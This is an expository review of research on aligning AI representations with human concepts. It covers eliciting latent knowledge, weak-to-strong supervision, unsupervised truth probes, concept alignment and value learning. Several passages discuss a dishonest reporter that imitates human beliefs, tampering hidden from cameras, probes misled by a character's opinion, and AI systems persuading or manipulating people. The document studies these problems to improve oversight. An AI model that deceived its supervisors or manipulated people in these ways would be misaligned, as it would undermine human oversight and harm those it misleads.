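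The organisation also found new counterexamples to the winning proposals. The penalty on abrupt changes fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. Some of the new counterexamples needed additional pessimistic assumptions, so the winning proposals narrowed the range of cases in which training would favour a dishonest reporter.

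These arguments show that each remedy can fail, but not how often it would. Most assume that translation is hard compared with imitating people. If networks tend to form the same concepts as people, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, translation could be short and a simple penalty might be enough. But a model that has read a lot of human writing has already learned much about what people believe, so the human simulator is easy to implement too.

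The Alignment Research Center's later work studies the predictor's internal workings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the problem of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag cases where the predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible, but for an unusual reason. The center has since worked towards formal explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

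### Values about things in one's own picture of the world

Christiano and colleagues consider only plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* concerns values, which are harder to translate because the things people value are parts of their own picture of the world.

People care about things they infer from the patterns of light on their retinas, such as trees and other people's happiness, not about the patterns themselves. They also care about how these things really are, even when they will never find out. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily.

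In Wentworth's model, a person has a utility function u(X), where X is the set of hidden variables in the person's own model of the world. The person can't observe X, so they rely only on their estimates of it and choose the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. An observer also can't tell from these choices how much the person values variables they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers their actions will never reach.

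Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world there is a genocide in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include a news broadcast of mass graves, so the person ranks it low. The AI may infer that people want genocides kept out of the news. The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but would then have to predict everything those actions would cause. They might even lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

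So far the AI has only confused an estimate with the truth, but the thing being estimated may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A medieval physician who wants to balance a patient's four humours may be a more realistic example. No variable in a modern model of the body corresponds to the humours. An AI that used the physician's model would make bad predictions. If it used its own model, it would have to decide whether the physician's goal means the patient's recovery, the signs the physician used to judge balance, or nothing at all.

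The physician would probably choose recovery, and people often revise their goals like this when their beliefs change. A model could try to learn how people make such revisions, but it would need evidence about what they would accept after learning something they don't yet know. Wentworth doesn't think the problem arises for every concept. Even an alien could recognise the pattern we call a tree, for example, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

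Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Even with a perfect reporter for the diamond, we would still have to decide what to do about humours, and a theory of which variables correspond to human concepts wouldn't by itself make a reporter honest.

### Learning from supervisors who are often wrong

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a model that knows far more than they do, so they use a small model in place of the fallible person. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI did this in three steps:

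1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. These are the weak labels, and many of them are wrong.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

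If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered 15/30 = 50% of the gap.

A student can do better than its supervisor because some errors are hard to copy. Suppose the supervisor gets 20% of true-or-false questions wrong at random. The student can't predict which ones, so it minimises its loss by giving the right answer a probability of 80% every time. The answer it rates more likely is then always right. But if the supervisor gets every question with a double negative wrong, and these make up 20% of the questions, the student can lower its loss by learning that mistake. It then scores 80%, like its supervisor. Human errors about things people can't perceive are probably more like this second kind, which follow a pattern the student can learn.

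On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst on the task closest to learning human preferences, training ChatGPT reward models, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

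Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. As a simplified example, suppose the student gives "true" a probability of 70% and the weak label is "false". Ordinary training pushes the probability towards zero. If the student's own answer counts three times as much as the label, the loss is lowest at 75%, so the student keeps its answer. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the term raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps only if the student's first answer tends to be right, because it reinforces confident mistakes just as strongly.

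When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every error and do no better than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of labelled examples grew.

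*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limit on what a student can learn from weak labels mainly to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and recommends against training for too long. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that pretraining must already have given the student some detectable trace of the intended concept. The student then improves until noise in the supervisor's labels stops further progress. So weak labels can help select a concept the student already has, but they are a poor way to teach it a new one.

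The results may also overstate how well human supervision would work. Burns and colleagues point out that the student was unlikely to have learned how a small model makes mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well and could imitate our errors more easily. Their students had also been trained on text in which people solved similar problems correctly, but a model with superhuman knowledge may have acquired some of it without such examples.

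Researchers have since tried to rely less on the supervisor's bad judgments. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct and discards the rest, but this requires a set of examples with known answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the supervisor criticises the student's work instead of labelling it, since a reader who can't judge a whole proof may still notice a gap in one step. This method improved strong models on tests of reasoning and alignment, but it works only if the criticism isn't misleading. The supervisor also has nothing to criticise when the problem is hidden from them, as when a camera still shows a diamond that has been stolen.

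### When another feature stands out more than the truth

If human labels are unreliable, researchers can try to do without them on the hard questions. They can train on easy questions and hope the result carries over to hard ones, as in the obvious method for the diamond. They can also search a model's internal numbers for something that behaves like truth. One such method, contrast-consistent search, fits a probe to pairs of contradictory answers. Its loss is low when one answer gets a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

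Other features besides truth fit this description. Suppose a prompt mentions a character, Alice, who has an opinion on every question. Alice agrees with one of two contradictory answers and not the other, so a probe for her opinion gets just as low a loss as a probe for the truth.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often such features mislead these methods. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. Their explanation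 is that agreement stands out more to a language model than punctuation or tense.

In another test, they used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and asked the model which were factually correct. For every method except combinations of one type of probe, the answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, in the earlier tests of competing features, fine-tuned language models followed the tone of a passage rather than whether it was a lie.

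Training on easy questions worked better for detecting malicious computer commands. The researchers trained a probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one 87% of the time. Methods that learned from the commands themselves didn't exceed 75% when at least 99% of their training examples were safe, as they might be in practice. But with a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe trained on numbers scored only 67%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a more hopeful picture of such probes, reporting reasonable generalisation from limited supervision.

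Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, and some of their datasets are artificial. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labelled questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly. They could measure all these failures because they knew the right answers. Someone who used the same methods on questions that nobody can answer might not notice that the probe had found Alice's opinion.

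### Teaching people the model's features

Researchers can teach people to recognise more features, instead of fitting the model to those they already recognise. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

To find a concept, the researchers compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with those it rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the preferred sequences scored higher. Many such directions would be useless or already familiar to people, so they applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning it fitted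 AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

Four top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves for those positions, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first set, although nobody had given them names or definitions for the concepts.

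The study had four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The players may also have become better at guessing what sort of move AlphaZero prefers. Still, it is some evidence that experts can learn from a machine's features. If they can, people could learn to recognise new features and then teach them to other models. For example, a radiologist who learned to see a new texture in tumour scans could label it for other models.

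This is much easier in chess than in the diamond case, because AlphaZero is trained to win, which is also what the grandmasters want. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and anyone who doubts a move can play out the game. If people learned a supposed sign of hidden tampering from a model, they would need an independent way to check that it tracked tampering. Otherwise they might learn a feature that reassures them but does not help protect the diamond.

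Learning a feature that bears on values may change what people want, which the chess study didn't test. A grandmaster who learns a new concept gets better at reaching a goal he already had, whereas someone who learns a new way of describing other people's welfare may also change her mind about what she wants for them. That could be an improvement, like the physician giving up humours for recovery, but a model that chose which concepts to teach could also steer people towards values that are easier for it to satisfy.

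## Does a model with human-aligned features serve human preferences?

If one of these methods gives a model the features its developers wanted, will the model do more of what people want? The usual argument that it will starts from the claim that people's preferences are about features of the world, such as whether a laptop stays dry. A model can't learn a preference about a feature that its representation leaves out. Teaching the model that feature should therefore help it learn the preference.

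At best, this argument shows that the model accurately represents what people prefer. To conclude that it serves people, we must also assume that it will act on those preferences.

### Learning from someone who sees things differently

The link between preferences and features is easiest to see when two people's concepts differ. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one, and believe the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may therefore disagree about how to share juice fairly even if both want equal shares, because the child judges by height and the adult by volume.

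Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what such differences do to inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward they are pursuing. The standard method assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the world, from the observed behaviour ζ:

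P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

With invented numbers, suppose that 90% of the time Alice picks her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach. One morning both places are clearly within reach, and she goes to the bakery. On two other mornings the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. If she knows about the building, these choices have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. The standard observer is therefore 90% sure that she prefers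 the restaurant. If she doesn't know, she had no choice on the last two mornings, so the probabilities are 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 if she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts with even odds on whether she knows is 83% sure that she prefers the bakery.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in small mazes, where some walkers didn't realise they could pass through gaps in the blocks. In the case that resembles Alice's, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% inferred the walker's preference correctly in this case, and at least 98% did in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's. The standard method's failure in the hard case matters more than the gap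 between those correlations, which is weak evidence about how people reason because there were only four scenarios.

The paper also gives a limit on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ sets how much future rewards count, and d measures the error in the person's picture, from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, an error of 0.02 reduces total reward by at most 1.8. Mistaking an open door for a wall is an error of 2, which raises the limit to 180, even though the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20. The formula therefore gives a useful limit for small misunderstandings, but not for large ones like Alice's.

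The observer in these tests knew about the gaps, but it went wrong because it couldn't represent that the walker didn't know about them. It needed to keep track of the walker's features alongside its own rather than replace its own with them. An assistant that shared Alice's picture of the city could never tell her about the unlocked building. Rane and colleagues similarly argue that when people don't apply for financial support because they have never heard of it, we shouldn't take that as a lack of interest.

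*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also puts shared representations before shared values. It accepts that RLHF and DPO work, but only where people and the model already describe the situation in compatible ways.

### Do human-like similarities help an agent learn values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested the argument's conclusion more directly in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate them from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness. Other people rated how similar the actions were.

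A simple program then learned each value by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions while learning, and the researchers tested it on the other 25. It predicted the score of an untried action from a fixed table of similarities between actions, which came from one of 20 language models.

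In an invented example, a program has learned that stealing a quarter scores 10 and paying for a coffee scores 70. It must now predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its table rates this as 80% like stealing and 20% like paying for coffee, a weighted average predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22. If the table is based on wording, and the shared word "pay" makes the action 70% like paying for coffee and 30% like stealing, the prediction is 52 and the program may well refuse to pay.

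The more a language model's similarities resembled people's, the better the program usually did on the untried actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty it was −0.24, which Wynn and colleagues don't count as a reliable effect. They suspect difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for an average rating to be meaningful.

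As a control, they gave the program a table based only on the length of each description. Among actions it had not tried, it chose an immoral one (rated below 50) about 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 times when it used people's own similarity ratings. They also gradually moved each language model's similarities towards the human ones, which improved the results for every model. This second experiment is better evidence than the correlations, because language models with different similarities also differ in other ways.

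The correlations are probably less certain than they look. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for correlations as weak as 0.13. Twenty models couldn't produce p-values that low, so the calculation must count repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence. For four of the values, including morality, programs with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while they were learning. The researchers explain that these were mostly actions just below the cutoff of 50, and that seriously bad ones became rarer. When nine chatbots made the choices themselves, the correlation with their average score was only 0.1, partly because most of them rarely chose an immoral action.

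This study also represents each value as a single number per action. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that such numbers don't capture how some values depend on others. For example, someone may value going to the gym only for their health. A model that stores a high number for the gym and another for health could keep recommending the gym after the person injures a knee, because neither number records that dependence.

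### Can a very different representation do as well?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) predict a U-shaped curve, in which models learn well from a few examples when their representations are either very similar to or very different from those of humans, and worst when they are in between.

Their derivation treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the chair?" Each answer is one bit. Let ε be the share of such questions on which the student's representation gives the opposite answer. Each bit then carries only

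C = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the student needs 1/C times as many answers:

| Share of opposite answers, ε | Answers needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

A student that disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can do as well as one that disagrees 10% of the time, but only if it knows to reverse every answer.

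Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most human-like networks were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the least human-like ones tended to do better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on photographs that networks tend to get wrong. On these photographs, the five most human-like networks by one measure averaged 59.9%, the five least human-like 30.9%, and the five closest to average similarity 10.3%. How far a network was from average similarity explained about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example per category.

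The theory may not explain the good results at the low end. A representation unrelated to ours would agree with us on about half of the questions, which is the worst case in the theory. Under the theory, a network with low similarity to people would do well only if it systematically contradicted us, which seems unlikely for networks trained to recognise everyday objects. The test also measured each network's distance from the average network rather than from 50% agreement. Some of the upturn comes from one family of networks, BEiT, whose members all have very low similarity to people and learn well from few examples.

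A simpler explanation is that a classifier only needs a representation that separates the categories, even if it doesn't space them as people do. In the cow and camel example, the network gave the background so much weight that its odd-one-out choices looked wrong, but a few labelled pictures could have corrected the weights. If so, a model can learn a preference without a human-like arrangement of features, provided training can find the relevant ones, though a human-like arrangement helps it find them with less data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion, that similarity to people is often sufficient but not necessary.

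They also warn that moving a model partway towards human representations could make it worse by taking it into the middle of the curve. But they compared different networks, whereas AligNet changed individual networks and mostly improved their one-shot learning.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The ten values in the study by Wynn and colleagues included social status and popularity. Human-like similarities helped the program learn what makes someone popular (a correlation of 0.45) about as much as they helped it learn what is honest (0.41). The representation was the same in both cases, and the program optimized for whichever value the researchers rewarded.

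The main objection to the argument is that a model can recognise what people want without being motivated to provide it. A carer and a con artist both benefit from knowing that a widower is lonely, which of his children he trusts, and what would make him feel safe. A model that learns to recognise these things becomes better at helping him or at conning him, depending on which it is motivated to do.

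AI systems can already move people towards goals that someone else has chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems and people argued for assigned positions on British policy. The AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did. In every experiment, other people chose what the systems argued for, and success meant changing the listener's opinion or donation, whether or not the listener benefited.

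But the results don't show that the systems understood their listeners especially well. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the systems gave. When they limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The shift from talking to an AI system also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months.

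Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. A manipulator may therefore need fewer human features than the comparison with the con artist suggests. In that case, keeping such features out of a model wouldn't do much to prevent manipulation.

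Defenders of the argument can reply that a model can only be trained to pursue a goal if it has the features the goal depends on. For example, no choice of reward weights will make a model try to relieve loneliness if loneliness isn't among its features. Once the model has that feature, training determines whether its weight is positive, negative or zero, so teaching the feature makes it possible to train a model to relieve loneliness, but also to increase it.

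Deliberately teaching a model human-aligned features is likely to help someone who wants to serve people more than someone who wants to exploit them. An exploiter usually has an easy measure of success, such as sales or clicks, and a model trained on sales will pick up any human weakness that predicts a sale, even if no one teaches the model about it. To help people, the model has to aim at something the sales record leaves out, such as whether the buyer later regrets the purchase.

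How a model represents values may also affect which motives it acquires. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained language models on one value and measured how their behaviour changed on others. The changes were reasonably predictable from how similar the models' internal activations were when they applied the two values. If a model represents honesty as close to bluntness, for example, training it to be honest might also make it rude. Better features could make training for a good motive more precise, though someone still has to choose the motive.

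### Whose features?

Most studies of human-aligned features average many people's answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that the average may not describe any of those people. Suppose a diner who doesn't eat pork gives pork dumplings a similarity of 0.9 to pork stew and 0.2 to vegetable dumplings. Another diner, who cares mainly about texture, reverses the two ratings. Both pairs of dishes then average 0.55. When the first diner sends back the pork dumplings, a model that uses the average will predict that she dislikes the vegetable dumplings and the pork stew equally.

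Such differences are common. In the odd-one-out task, people agreed with their own earlier answers much more than with other people's. The raters in the study by Wynn and colleagues were all English-speaking internet users in the United States. The researchers caution that moral judgments vary considerably between individuals and cultures, citing the Moral Machine experiment, which measured this variation. Their results can't show whether similarity ratings from Americans would help a program learn the values of people elsewhere.

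People can disagree about how much a feature matters or about which features there are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, address disagreement about how much features matter. A separate model for every user needs more data than most users will provide, and devices such as medical exoskeletons require safety checks for each version. A single model for everyone tends to neglect minorities. Their method learns a few models, each for a group of like-minded users:

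1. Train a network on everyone's recorded robot movements to predict how the robot's state will change. This produces a shared representation and uses no human judgments.
2. Start with several reward models on top of it, and assign each user to the one that best explains which movements they labelled good or bad.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own users, with a small weight on everyone else so that a group with few members doesn't distort it. Then repeat the assignment.

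In a hypothetical group of ten users, seven want a robot to walk fast and three want it to walk steadily. A fast robot gives the seven a satisfaction score of 0.9, so the average is 0.69, but the other three, the worst-off 30%, get only 0.2. Offering both a fast and a steady version could give everyone 0.9.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with 30 users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short movements. With three or five groups, it did better than a single shared model or individual models, on average and for the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely held when the researchers corrupted up to 28% of the labels.

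The users were simulated too. All of them judged a given robot by the same three features, such as stability and energy efficiency, and differed only in how much weight they gave each one, so it makes sense that one shared representation was enough. It might not be enough for the child and the adult with the juice, because the child would need a feature that the adult considers a mistake. When people differ like this, a model can represent both features and record who uses which, but someone still has to decide whose feature determines the shares.

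### Features that people use but disavow

People sometimes rely on features they would reject on reflection. Whether a model should have these features depends on what the model would use them for.

In the example of the recruiter who unknowingly favours good-looking candidates, the model that scores applications should have no feature for looks, so the employer shouldn't give it photographs. It could still pick up on looks indirectly, for instance from an interviewer's warmer notes. To find out, the employer has to measure looks separately, perhaps with another model that has no say in the decision, and see whether the scores correlate with them.

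A chatbot should represent length and headings without treating them as signs of quality, even though raters like long answers with many headings. It needs to represent headings because some users ask for them. The bird classifiers showed that networks can encode a feature they barely use. But Wynn and colleagues note that many methods make a model's visible outputs less problematic while leaving internal biases that resurface later, so developers would have to keep checking whether the chatbot relies on these features.

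A person trying to quit smoking may wish he didn't feel the craving that a picture of a cigarette triggers. A model that chooses what to show him should learn which pictures have this effect and rely heavily on that feature to avoid showing them. If it learned only from his clicks, it might show him more of them.

Some features are better left out of a model. A pricing system could learn to recognise customers who are in a hurry or in distress, because they will pay more. Few customers would endorse this use, and the system doesn't need the feature for anything else. A crisis helpline, however, has good reason to recognise distress.

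These verdicts depend on who gets to disavow the feature. A recruiter may see nothing wrong with favouring attractive people, but the rejected candidates would object. Since the decision is about them, their objection should count even if the recruiter never changes his mind.

### When a non-human feature predicts better

Restricting a model to human features can make it less accurate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths say human representations don't help in areas like protein folding and drug design, because the model has to match physical laws rather than people. Rane and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players with a move he said no human would have made.

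Medical images are a harder case, because a feature that radiologists can't see may be a real sign of disease or only a trace of the scanner. Suppose one model uses only visible features and finds 85% of tumours at every hospital. A second model also uses an invisible texture, and finds 93% of tumours at hospitals where the texture reflects disease but 70% where it doesn't. Suppose also that the models have the same rate of false alarms and the hospitals are equally busy. The second model then finds more tumours overall if the texture reflects disease at more than about 65% of hospitals.

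A patient wants her doctors to find the tumour, and she has no obvious reason to care whether a radiologist can see the feature. She could reasonably prefer the second model if her hospital has tested it on its own scans against biopsy results, which don't depend on anyone's eyesight, and the first model if it hasn't. She might also want the hospital to repeat the test whenever it buys a new scanner.

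In other tasks, people have reasons to prefer human features even if they make the model somewhat less accurate. Pedestrians have to anticipate what a self-driving car will do, so they may prefer one whose mistakes resemble a human driver's. A defendant may want a judge to rely only on reasons the defendant can understand and dispute, even if an unexplained pattern might make the prediction more accurate. Like the employer who refuses to hire based on looks, the defendant cares about the grounds for the decision.

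Human-like features can also matter more than accuracy when a model teaches people. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which students generally learned more from machine teachers whose representations were closer to their own. Students did about as well with a teacher that was wrong 40% of the time but had a representational similarity of 0.8 as with one that was never wrong but had a similarity of 0.3. The tasks were simple, and a model with a 40% error rate would be unsuitable for training radiologists. But a hospital might sensibly use one model to find tumours and a more human-like one to teach its students.
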